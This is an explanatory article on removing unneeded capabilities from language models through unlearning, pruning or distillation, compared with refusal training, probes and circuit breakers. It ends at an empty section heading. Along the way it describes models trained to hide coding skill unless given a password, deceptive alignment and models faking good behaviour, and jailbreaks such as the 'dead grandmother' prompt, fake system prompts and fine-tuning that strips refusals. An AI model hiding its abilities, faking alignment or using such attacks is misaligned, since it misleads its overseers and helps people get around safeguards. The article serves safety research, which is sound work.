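# Deliberately Removing a Model's Unneeded Capabilities as a Stage of Safety Training

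## What it means to narrow a trained model

Narrowing a language model means training or editing it so that it keeps the abilities its deployment needs and loses the others. Models have these unneeded abilities because developers first make a system with some ability at almost everything, and then build a product that uses a small part of it.

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining then adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of this text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Post-training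 prepares it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Safety training is part of post-training. Its most familiar form is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests but leaves its ability to fulfil them in place.

Developers don't choose a general model's abilities one by one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, where the material is roughly whatever people have written down. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that the best models at mathematics and code also contain knowledge of Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis,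 and that a coding assistant contains much knowledge it will never need. Developers accept this extra knowledge because one general model can serve many products.

### A model that only writes Python

Take a model that a company deploys only to write Python code. A request for a function that sorts invoices by date is in-distribution, meaning an input of the kind the deployment exists to handle. Requests for a lasagne recipe, a legal opinion or a virology protocol are off-distribution, and so is everything else. Real assistants do answer such requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, mention shopping bots that give coding advice. (They use the vocabulary differently: a request that the model should refuse still counts as "in-distribution" for them if its kind appeared in the training data.)

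The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. A Python script that simulates an epidemic contains some epidemiology, and its comments are probably in English. A request for malware written in Python is within the deployment's distribution, so narrowing to Python does not protect against harm that a user can do with Python.

### Capability and behaviour

A behaviour is what a model does on a given input, while a capability is what it could do on some other input or after further training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, because they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill, gets it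 to do so. For example, a reasonable prompt for testing whether a model can translate French words could tell it to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary.

A capability is *hidden* from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid coding ability by training models to write good code when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A tester without the password would have wrongly concluded that the models were bad at coding.

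*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. A capability is present in a model $M$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[\,m(M; q, p)\,\right] \geq \tau$$

Here $q$ is a query from a distribution $Q$ (Python problems, say), $p$ is a way of phrasing the prompt, $m$ is a score such as the share of problems solved, and $\tau$ is a baseline that the average score must exceed by a good margin. The score must also be robust to small changes in wording. The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

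On either account, a refusal is evidence only about the model's behaviour. If the Python model responds to a virology question by saying that it only helps with Python, it may know a great deal about virology or nothing.

### Suppression and erasure

A developer who tries to remove a model's virology capability may suppress it or erase it. A suppressed capability no longer shows in the model's outputs, but someone can restore it with little effort. An erased capability is gone, and restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. The natural comparison is with a filtered-data baseline, a model trained without the unwanted data, which some papers call an oracle.

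The definition depends on how much training it takes to restore a capability, because a model's outputs can't show whether the capability is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew English and Korean until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a baseline trained only on English. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first learned it significantly faster.

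*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a level between the two outcomes, called representation-level attenuation, in which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but an attacker can recover part of it. Its highest level, true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data, in its internal representations as well as its outputs. This is stricter than the cost test, and the paper reports that none of the method families it reviewed meets it. *SoK* (2025), another survey, gives some reasons. Real removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of compute and can make the model less useful, and it is hard to guarantee that the change is irreversible. Some methods therefore aim for suppression from the start.

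### Saying what should go and what should stay

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. It usually starts from two collections of examples: a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep.

In work on data deletion, these sets are parts of the training data, and the forget set is the records that a person or publisher wants removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for this case and require the altered model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on the same data minus the forget set. By that standard, much of the work on dangerous capabilities that is called unlearning is suppression, editing or refusal. Lee and colleagues use the looser sense common in safety research, in which the two sets are curated examples of wanted and unwanted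 capabilities and need not come from the training data. Narrowing needs the looser sense because no one could list every document that taught a model a capability such as cooking.

Active scoping removes capabilities named in advance. The company with the Python model might name virology, nerve agents and phishing, and the model could still give the lasagne recipe. Somebody then has to decide what each name covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry too, and whether forgetting Stephen King covers his life, his books or the adaptations. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it still has.

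Passive scoping lists what to keep and degrades everything else by default. The company would assemble a retain set of Python work and no forget set. This approach is attractive because it also covers dangers nobody thought to name, but it makes deciding what to include in the retain set difficult. If the company leaves out the English of its customers' bug reports, the narrowed model may no longer be able to read them. Such damage to abilities the deployment needed is called collateral loss. Anyone who wants to check a passively scoped model must also still sample the skills it should have lost, and there is no complete list of those.

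### Four candidate methods

Narrow fine-tuning continues training on only the intended task, in the hope that the model will lose earlier abilities as it trains on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives one early reason to doubt that this works. After training on 200,000 examples from a single domain, a model still scored about 82 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

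Pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts of a network, typically those that contribute least to the task worth keeping. For example, the method in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) identifies neurons that are irrelevant to a chosen language, domain or task, and removes those that are irrelevant to all three.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Michaud and colleagues did this with Python documents alone, so a student starting from random weights was never trained on anything else.

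Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an automated attack tries to make it fail by perturbing its internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) covers models of up to seven billion parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted form, in which the attack steers the activations toward a particular bad behaviour.

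### Who might want the capabilities back

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what an outsider can do to the model.

In one threat model, outsiders can only send prompts, usually through an interface the developer controls. They can search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safety training, and can automate the search, but they cannot access the weights. The developer can put filters around the model, monitor for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o when outside testers found the April 2025 update excessively sycophantic.

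In the other threat model, outsiders can fine-tune the model or have its weights. The clearest case is a model with published weights, which anyone can download, strip of its filters, retrain and share. Casper and colleagues count over three million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and no one can recall the copies. This threat model can also apply to a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service, although the developer can monitor what customers do.

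Casper and colleagues grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the work onerous. This is why erasure should be defined by how much work it takes to restore a capability. Requiring that restoration be impossible would be pointless, since someone with the weights can always teach the model virology from textbooks. Narrowing might make this take as much work as it would with a model that had never learned virology.

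The useful definition of a capability also depends on the threat model. Greenblatt and colleagues say their definition covers capabilities that a user with prompt access or a misaligned model could exploit, but misses those that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Shankar and colleagues say that behavioural suppression holds against casual prompting but fails against a persistent automated search, and that only true forgetting offers any robustness against someone with the weights. Suppressing virology capabilities might therefore be enough for a Python model behind a well-guarded interface, but they would need to be erased if the model were available for public download.

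### What would count as success

The Python model has been narrowed successfully if it does as well as before on the same Python tests, and if its other skills would take as much training to regain as to learn from scratch. The second condition is easy to leave untested. Michaud and colleagues pruned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how well the pruned model predicted Python documents. They list as a limitation that they did not test what it had lost outside Python.

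The second half needs a qualification, because Python programming depends on some off-distribution skills, such as arithmetic and reading instructions in English. A method that erased those skills would fail the first half. The retraining standard of Yoon and colleagues suggests that an ability may stay if the model retrained without the unwanted data would also have it.

For passive scoping, however, that reference model would be one trained only on Python, and it might program badly. Michaud and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy problem, where small networks had to determine whether a set of 16 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In their experiments, 27 of 40 networks learned this task when the training mix also included simpler versions with four bits each, but none of 40 did when it contained only the 16-bit version. They call the task contrived, and it is unclear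 how strongly the effect carries over to real code.

A more workable comparison is made one skill at a time. For example, researchers could test whether the narrowed model needs as much fine-tuning to learn virology as a general model whose developers filtered virology out of its training data. The general model would still know related biology, so a narrowed model that had really lost everything outside Python should need at least as much fine-tuning.

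Narrowing a finished general model means removing the abilities its deployment does not need, so that fewer are available for misuse or misbehaviour. There are two main alternatives. Yunis and colleagues leave the abilities in place and train the model to answer relevant requests and refuse all others. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filters the pretraining data so that the model never learns the unwanted material, in this case knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

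## The case for removing every capability a deployment does not need

Stephen Casper, later the first author of the survey of open-weight risks cited above, argued for narrowing models in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda he posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023. He observed that developers try to make models bad at certain things and often fail, since a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning brings the ability back. He concluded that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge its application needs. An image generator, for example, can be useful for many purposes without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

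Casper's main reason for removing unneeded capabilities is that it may prevent failures that nobody can elicit, or even think of, before deployment. His examples are trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other aims) and misuse that no one foresaw. Developers usually fix a bad behaviour by training the model against examples of it, which is impossible if nobody has found any. Narrowing does not need examples. If the Python model can no longer write a persuasive letter, neither a hidden trigger nor a clever user can make it write one.

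This argument covers only failures that depend on the removed capabilities. A trojan that makes the model put security holes in customers' code would use the coding skill the company wanted to keep. Still, some of the more worrying misbehaviour depends on knowledge that few deployments need. Thomas Kwa, commenting on Casper's post, suggested that developers might eventually want to remove basically every capability they can without unacceptable collateral damage. He would prioritise those that would let a system do the most harm, such as the ability to improve itself, escape or change its own goals. Barez and colleagues propose something similar for a model's knowledge of its own situation. A misaligned model could use facts about its training and its human reviewers to earn undeserved reward or fake good behaviour, and a Python assistant could do its job without those facts.

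### Why list what to keep

The same reasoning favours passive scoping over active scoping. Active scoping requires a developer to foresee which capabilities could cause harm, and nobody has foreseen the cases that worry Casper most. For passive scoping, the developer only has to know what its own product needs. Omissions also have different consequences. If the company with the Python model forgets to list knowledge of nerve agents for removal, it may learn of the omission from an attacker. If it forgets to keep the English used in bug reports, customers will probably complain within days, and it can add the missing examples and train again.

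Casper also suggested drawing on continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without catastrophic forgetting of old ones. Some of its methods estimate which weights the old tasks depend on and discourage changes to them. Scoping aims to make the network lose old abilities, and Casper thought some continual learning methods could work with the sign flipped, so that training encourages forgetting. He also thought there might be many ways to make networks more forgetful that nobody has looked for, because the field regarded forgetting as bad.

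He offered this as an idea to try and had no experiment to support it. He also cited evidence that large pretrained models are very resistant to forgetting, so he did not expect ordinary fine-tuning to remove the unneeded capabilities.

### Least privilege

Adriano Hernandez's MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (2025), bases the argument on the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which each user and program gets only the permissions its work requires. The principle helps against threats that nobody has identified. For example, if an account can only read invoices, a thief who steals its password can only read invoices, no matter how the theft happened.

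Hernandez treats passive scoping as this principle applied to models. He argues that it would ease concerns about both jailbreaks and loss of control, because developers cannot anticipate every attack or every unwanted capability. He also argues that researchers have underexplored one way of doing it, which is to edit a model's weights and activations after training. (His own attempt, a filter on the model's activations, improved safety over light fine-tuning and prompting but left room for improvement.)

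Hernandez also co-wrote *Scoping LLMs* (Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which draws on two related security rules. Under need-to-know, armies and intelligence services share information only with people who have a specific need for it, whatever their rank. Under default deny, a network blocks every connection that nobody has explicitly allowed. Delcourt and colleagues think AI companies are instead fighting unsafe behaviour case by case, even though people do not agree on a full list of unacceptable uses. They want each organisation to limit the AI service it builds according to the organisation's purpose.

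The analogy gives a good reason to narrow a model but is a weaker guide to how to do it. An operating system keeps permissions separate from programs, so an administrator can withdraw one permission and leave the others unchanged, but a network's weights have no such divisions. A firewall can deny everything by default with a single rule, whereas a training stage usually needs some material to push the model away from. In their own fine-tuning experiment, Delcourt and colleagues used biology texts as the material to keep and a sample from a general text collection to represent everything else. That sample is in effect a very broad forget set, and it can represent only what it contains.

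### What a scoped model would have to withstand

Casper listed eight things a good scoping method should achieve. He illustrated them with a model that should know nothing useful for bioterrorism.

| Requirement | Casper's example |
|---|---|
| Works in typical use | The model fails a test of knowledge for making new pathogens |
| Works in unusual use | It also fails when the test is in a language with little training text |
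| Resists jailbreaks | It gives no bioweapon instructions under prompts that got bomb-making instructions from GPT-4 |
| Resists fine-tuning | It still fails the tests after fine-tuning to be unconditionally helpful, or on a little dual-use biology |
| Resists relearning in context | It cannot help a would-be bioterrorist who shows it relevant papers |
| Leaves no internal traces | Nobody can train a probe on its internals that tells whether a described procedure would work |
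| Beats simple baselines | It is safer than an ordinary model told to pretend it knows no such facts |
| Avoids side effects | It is still a helpful assistant and can pass a secondary-school biology exam |

Casper expected prompting to be easy to beat, and the little evidence available supports him. Delcourt and colleagues tried several prompts to confine two small Llama 3.2 models to science and mathematics questions. The prompts either changed little or made performance much worse.

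Relearning in context is much harder to prevent. Casper thought it was probably fine for a scoped model to retrieve facts from a text in its context, or draw simple inferences from them, as long as it could not do new work in the forbidden field. But retrieval alone may be enough to cause harm. Casper and colleagues cite a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats, because its training data had been filtered, but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. They think a model without such knowledge might be worse than an expert one at finding and using this material, just as people without expertise are, but they know of no direct test in large models. Without such a test, it is unclear how much removing knowledge reduces the risk from a model that can search the web.

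Side effects are also difficult to measure. The commenter Gabe M suggested testing unlearning on fictional worlds such as Harry Potter, which are harmless and mostly separate from other knowledge. Casper replied that this separateness might also be a flaw, because the capabilities worth removing belong to fields like biotechnology, and a method that removed mathematics and physics along with biotechnology would be worrying. He proposed a grid in which researchers make a model unlearn one textbook at a time, try several ways of recovering the knowledge, and then give the model exams in every subject. A good method would lower the score only in the matching subject.

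### Does a model need to know about harm?

Another commenter, MiguelDev, asked how models that do not know the ideas behind harmful information could protect themselves from bad actors. RogerDearnaley agreed that models should not be dishonest, but wanted them to understand dishonesty well enough to notice it in people. His example was the "dead grandmother" jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to recite dangerous instructions.

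Barez and colleagues make the most technical version of this objection. If a developer removes a model's detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities, the model may fail to recognise and avoid similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. Its safeguards may therefore depend on some of the knowledge the developer is trying to remove.

The evidence is thin so far. MiguelDev reported that GPT-2 XL learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo did, and attributed this to the harmful text in GPT-2's training data, but the models differ in many other ways. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites more relevant work, suggesting that a model trained without any data on an unwanted capability represents it poorly, and that this can make the capability harder to control later.

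The strength of the objection depends on what the developer removes. Casper distinguishes facts, tendencies (such as dishonesty) and skills. Vigilance is less important when the model doesn't know the dangerous facts. A model that does not know how to culture plague bacteria cannot reveal the method in response to the grandmother trick, whether or not it recognises the trick. The objection is stronger where a deployment uses knowledge of harm for defence. A Python model that had forgotten how attackers exploit code would probably write exploitable code, so the company should keep that knowledge and accept the risk that comes with it.

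A developer can also put the knowledge of what is harmful in another system. Siddiqui and colleagues describe classifier models that check requests before they reach the main model and responses before they reach the user. The classifier can recognize a bioweapon request even if the main model can't. Like any outside filter, this works only when users reach the model through an interface the company controls.

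### Dangerous skills from harmless facts

The forum user aog, also commenting on Casper's post, pointed out that academic work on unlearning is mostly about data deletion, but a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks, which no one would think to remove.

Barez and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, often from different fields, and is spread more widely through the weights than a single fact, which may be fairly localised. They also suggest, without testing it, that a model which has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether models learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous text in realistic settings, and how much data this takes.

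One commenter in the forum thread replied that removing the plainly hazardous documents would still help, because the model would have to work out the missing steps through explicit reasoning, which is easier to monitor. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model's written reasoning does not always represent how it reached its decision, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes.

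A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to active scoping. If a developer removes only knowledge of nerve agents, the model still has the chemistry needed to reconstruct it. If the developer of the Python model removes everything the model does not need, most of that chemistry goes too. This does little for a chemistry tutor, which would need to keep much of it.

Siddiqui and colleagues answer a more general version of the objection, which they call the "Futility of Removal". The objection is that knowledge in large models is so interconnected that nobody can remove a hazardous capability without harming general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to recover is still worthwhile because most realistic attackers have limited resources. That seems right for amateurs, but it is less reassuring about a well-funded group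 that has the weights.

### Broad deployments

Many useful products are general assistants, and a list of what they need would be very long. Casper wrote that he was not arguing for using only very narrow AI, since many systems should have broad abilities, and that no system needs to be able to do everything. This is true, but passive scoping removes less as the list grows, and what remains includes dual-use knowledge such as virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help someone make a pathogen. For a general assistant, the practical option may be to remove a few named capabilities.

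To get around this, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose in *No More, No Less* to keep one model and limit how much of it each request can use, since each request is usually narrow even when the deployment is broad. RogerDearnaley suggested a similar idea in 2023 under the name "switchable scoping".

In their system a monitor examines the request, an allocator chooses a privilege level $g$, and an enforcer applies it inside the model. To make this possible, Rauba and colleagues replace selected weight matrices with a product of two matrices, $B$ and $A$, and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

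$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}\,A_{(i,:)}$$

A lower $g$ gives a matrix of lower rank, which can perform a smaller range of computations. Everything the model can compute at a low setting it can also compute at a higher one. The allocator's rule $\phi$ should then give out as little privilege as possible while the model still does its work:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[g(x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r(x,y)\right] \geq u_0$$

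Here $x$ is a request, $y$ the model's response, $r$ a score between 0 and 1, and $u_0$ the average score the deployer requires. Rauba and colleagues report suppressing targeted capabilities with limited damage to others.

This method suppresses capabilities by design, so the deployer, or anyone else with all the weights, can restore the full model by raising $g$. It also depends on the allocator judging requests correctly, and the allocator might grant the privilege needed to answer a virology question that a user has disguised as something harmless.

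### Casper's position since 2025

Casper is one of three lead writers of the *Singapore Consensus*, which contains a version of his original argument. According to the Consensus, risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence within a domain, and systems with all three are the hardest to control. A self-driving car better than any human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. The accompanying report on AI agents also puts least privilege first among its ten principles.

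It recommends more modest methods than the 2023 agenda does. To limit generality, it proposes unlearning in specific high-risk domains, which is active scoping. It says that current algorithms can make models safer but also prevent some good uses of what they remove, and that robust removal has been a persistent challenge.

Casper and colleagues are more doubtful still. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred training steps, each of which may use many examples. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest running the methods for much longer, or during pretraining, and studying models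 that never learned a topic to design better training objectives. But they acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge.

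## The case for keeping capabilities and restricting behaviour

If training after pretraining cannot reliably remove what a model knows, a developer can leave the knowledge in place and control when the model uses it. The developer can do this by training the model's habits, putting a filter around the model, or adding a setting that limits how much of the network runs.

### How refusal training works

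In the supervised version of refusal training, developers collect requests the model should decline and pair each one with a refusal. The company with the Python model could pair a request for a lasagne recipe with "I cannot answer that", and mix in Python requests with good answers. Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving those responses. Yunis and colleagues write it as

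$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{rej}}$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}$ covers the good answers, $L_{\text{rej}}$ covers the refusals, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them (they use 1).

Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. For the lasagne request, the refusal is marked as better than the recipe, and for a Python request, the code is marked as better than a refusal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one and penalises large changes from the model's original predictions.

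Neither method rewards the model for forgetting how to make lasagne. It only has to recognise the request and start a refusal.

### Why developers prefer it

The main attraction is that one general model can serve everyone. Rauba and colleagues criticise this arrangement but concede that separate models for different users would be inefficient and costly.

Restrictions also take little data to add. Yunis and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried could work with as few as 128 training examples, although results varied between tasks. A company could therefore set up a new deployment quickly, and if it restricted too much or too little, it could change the examples and train again from the original model. A developer who had erased a skill by mistake would have to teach it again or restore a copy saved before the erasure.

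### How fine-tuning undoes it

The small amount of training needed to restrict a model's behaviour is also a weakness when other people can train the model. Delcourt and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people can often easily recover harmful knowledge from models fine-tuned for safety. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, in a paper cited by Rauba and colleagues, that fine-tuning an aligned model compromises its safety even when users do not intend this. A customer who adapts a model to its own product may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

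Yunis and colleagues compared a model's internal activations before and after training it to reject irrelevant requests. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely changed the activations except near the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to respond. This suggests that an attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to reverse a late, shallow change and does not have to teach it anything. That is an inference, because Yunis and colleagues tested their models against hostile prompts, not against further fine-tuning.

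Reversal could be even simpler in their setup. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix, so anyone who has the original weights can leave the correction off. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of the size they used has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Refusals are also vulnerable to patience. Rauba and colleagues point out that if a prompt gets a forbidden response with probability $p$ on each attempt, an attacker who makes $n$ independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

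$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, then the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. A provider can notice a thousand similar requests and close the account, but it can't see requests to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

### A model that rejects everything irrelevant

Ordinary refusal training declines a small set of requests and answers the rest. Yunis and colleagues reversed the proportions in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, which is the most thorough test of whether a restricted model can "default deny". They define scoping as a function $f_\theta$ that takes any query $q$ and gives either a response from the set $R$ of valid responses or a rejection, written $\bot$:

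$$f_\theta(q) \in R \;\text{ if } q \in D_{\text{rel}}, \qquad f_\theta(q) = \bot \;\text{ if } q \in D_{\text{irr}}$$

$D_{\text{rel}}$ contains the relevant queries and $D_{\text{irr}}$ contains all others. The model must also answer relevant queries as well as it did before, so a model that rejects everything fails. The definition covers only the model's outputs.

The experiments used the instruction-trained models Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The requests came mainly from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with worked examples. Yunis and colleagues grouped the tasks into categories such as sentiment analysis, summarisation, story writing and working out the result of a described program. They usually trained a model on 2,048 relevant and 2,048 irrelevant requests, then measured how often it rejected relevant requests, irrelevant requests of kinds seen in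 training, and irrelevant requests of new kinds.

They compared five methods, and gave the model the system prompt in all of them:

- A system prompt tells the model to answer only requests about, say, sentiment analysis and to respond "I cannot answer that" to anything else.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers and refusals, as described above.
- DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.
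- A probe leaves the model unchanged. It is a small separate network that reads the model's activations and decides whether the request may go through.
- Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal processing of irrelevant requests.

The last method needs more explanation. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a prompt $x$ at certain layers, and $h'(x)$ the activations after training. Circuit breaker training combines two losses:

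$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h(x) - h'(x) \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{break}} = \max\{0,\; \cos(h(x), h'(x))\}$$

Circuit breakers train a model to keep its activations on relevant prompts unchanged and to shift its activations on irrelevant prompts until they are at right angles to the originals. The model then usually responds to irrelevant prompts with broken text, often repeating the same word. Yunis and colleagues counted this repetition as a rejection, so a high score for circuit breakers does not mean that users would get a polite refusal.

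### Requests of a kind the model has not seen

A restricted model will meet requests that its developer did not think of. When sentiment analysis was the only permitted task, the system prompt alone was not enough, and the trained methods worked better on some models than on others. Yunis and colleagues then gave Mistral-7B several permitted tasks at once. In one experiment, they permitted six kinds of language task and trained the model to reject mathematics and program execution. In the other, they swapped the two groups. Question answering and everyday requests, such as recipes, were not in the training data in either experiment.

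| Method | Language tasks: score | Relevant requests rejected | Unseen kinds rejected | Maths and programs: score | Relevant requests rejected | Unseen kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 42% | 0.15 | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 28% | 0.26 | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 54% | 0.23 | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 91% | – | 4% | 93% |
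| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 79% | 0.14 | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 54% | 0.27 | 26% | 64% |

The score is a rough measure of quality on permitted tasks, from 0 to 1. Every method except the system prompt rejected at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds used in training, but the methods differed on kinds not used in training. Supervised fine-tuning gave nearly the best answers and almost never rejected a legitimate request, but in the first experiment it rejected only 28% of irrelevant requests of unseen kinds. The system prompt rejected more, though the results vary enough that the difference may be noise. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to reject maths and programming requests rather than everything outside its job.

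When Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of irrelevant request to the training data, supervised fine-tuning became much better at rejecting kinds that were not in the data. Circuit breakers did relatively better when there were few kinds, but they were difficult to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could change the results wildly. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. For the Python model, the company could easily collect requests about cooking, law, medicine and hundreds of other subjects without having to decide which are dangerous.

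Restrictions can also separate closely related tasks. Yunis and colleagues trained models to summarise news and reject other summarisation requests. Most methods worked when the training data included these similar tasks as ones to reject. In tests on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the larger models generally did better, and the probe did poorly on the small ones.

Delcourt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried a simpler probe on their two Llama 3.2 models, again permitting only science and mathematics. They counted a rejection as a wrong answer. On the three-billion-parameter model, the probe cut accuracy on humanities questions from 67% to under 1%, while accuracy on the permitted subjects fell from 51% to 44%. On the one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the permitted subjects fell much further, from 38% to 20%.

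### When users try to get around the restriction

Yunis and colleagues also tested the Mistral models with hostile prompts. Some inserted a second, false system prompt that permitted the forbidden task. Some began with a legitimate exchange before making an irrelevant request, and others ended the request with text that looked like the start of a helpful answer. In the most elaborate attack, another language model repeatedly rewrote the request until the target model complied, although cost limited this test to ten prompts per category.

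The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning performed poorly, and DPO often failed. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate requests. The probe also performed well but rejected too many legitimate requests. Yunis and colleagues think circuit breakers are harder to get around because they change the activations throughout the prompt. Still, they write that none of the methods is close to perfect.

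It is slightly embarrassing for a company if its shopping bot sometimes writes a poem on request. The same failure rate would be much more serious for requests for instructions for making a nerve agent, so a company should not rely on a high average rejection rate to stop a determined user.

### Judging relevance from internal features

All the methods above except the system prompt need examples of irrelevant requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to do without such examples in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. Their method learns what the model's internal processing looks like on relevant text and flags anything that looks unusual.

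It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as company acquisitions or software updates. At each layer, Shaheen and Mendelson keep the ten most active features after discarding very common ones. They then count how often feature $i$ in one layer precedes feature $j$ in the next, and turn the counts into probabilities:

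$$P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha D}$$

For each pair of neighbouring layers, $n_{ij}$ is the number of relevant texts in which feature $i$ is active in the earlier layer and feature $j$ in the later one. $n_i$ is the total of these counts for feature $i$, $D$ is the number of features, and the small constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A new request gets a high anomaly score if it activates pairs of features across neighbouring layers that were rare in the relevant texts.

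The detector was tested on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. A common measure of such detectors is the chance that they score a random irrelevant text higher than a random relevant one, where guessing would give 50%. With newsgroup posts as the relevant text, the detector achieved 92% to 99% on the smaller model, depending on the irrelevant text. A rival method, which compares the original model with a version fine-tuned on the relevant text, achieved over 99%. But the new method was better at separating news stories by subject, with 88% to 98% on the smaller model against 73% to 82% for the rival.

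Some of its errors in the news test were reasonable. When only business news was permitted, the technology stories it let through were mostly about earnings and markets, such as one on Intel's higher profits.

It did much worse on CLINC150, a set of customer requests covering 150 specific purposes. To catch 95% of the irrelevant requests, the smaller model would also have rejected 83% of the relevant ones, and the larger model 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to distinguish such specific purposes. Filtering might be easier for a Python assistant, since code looks distinctive, but a general assistant that must answer questions about vaccines and reject questions about making viruses more dangerous would have to make a very fine distinction. These tests also included no attempts to disguise a request.

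### Limiting the network at run time

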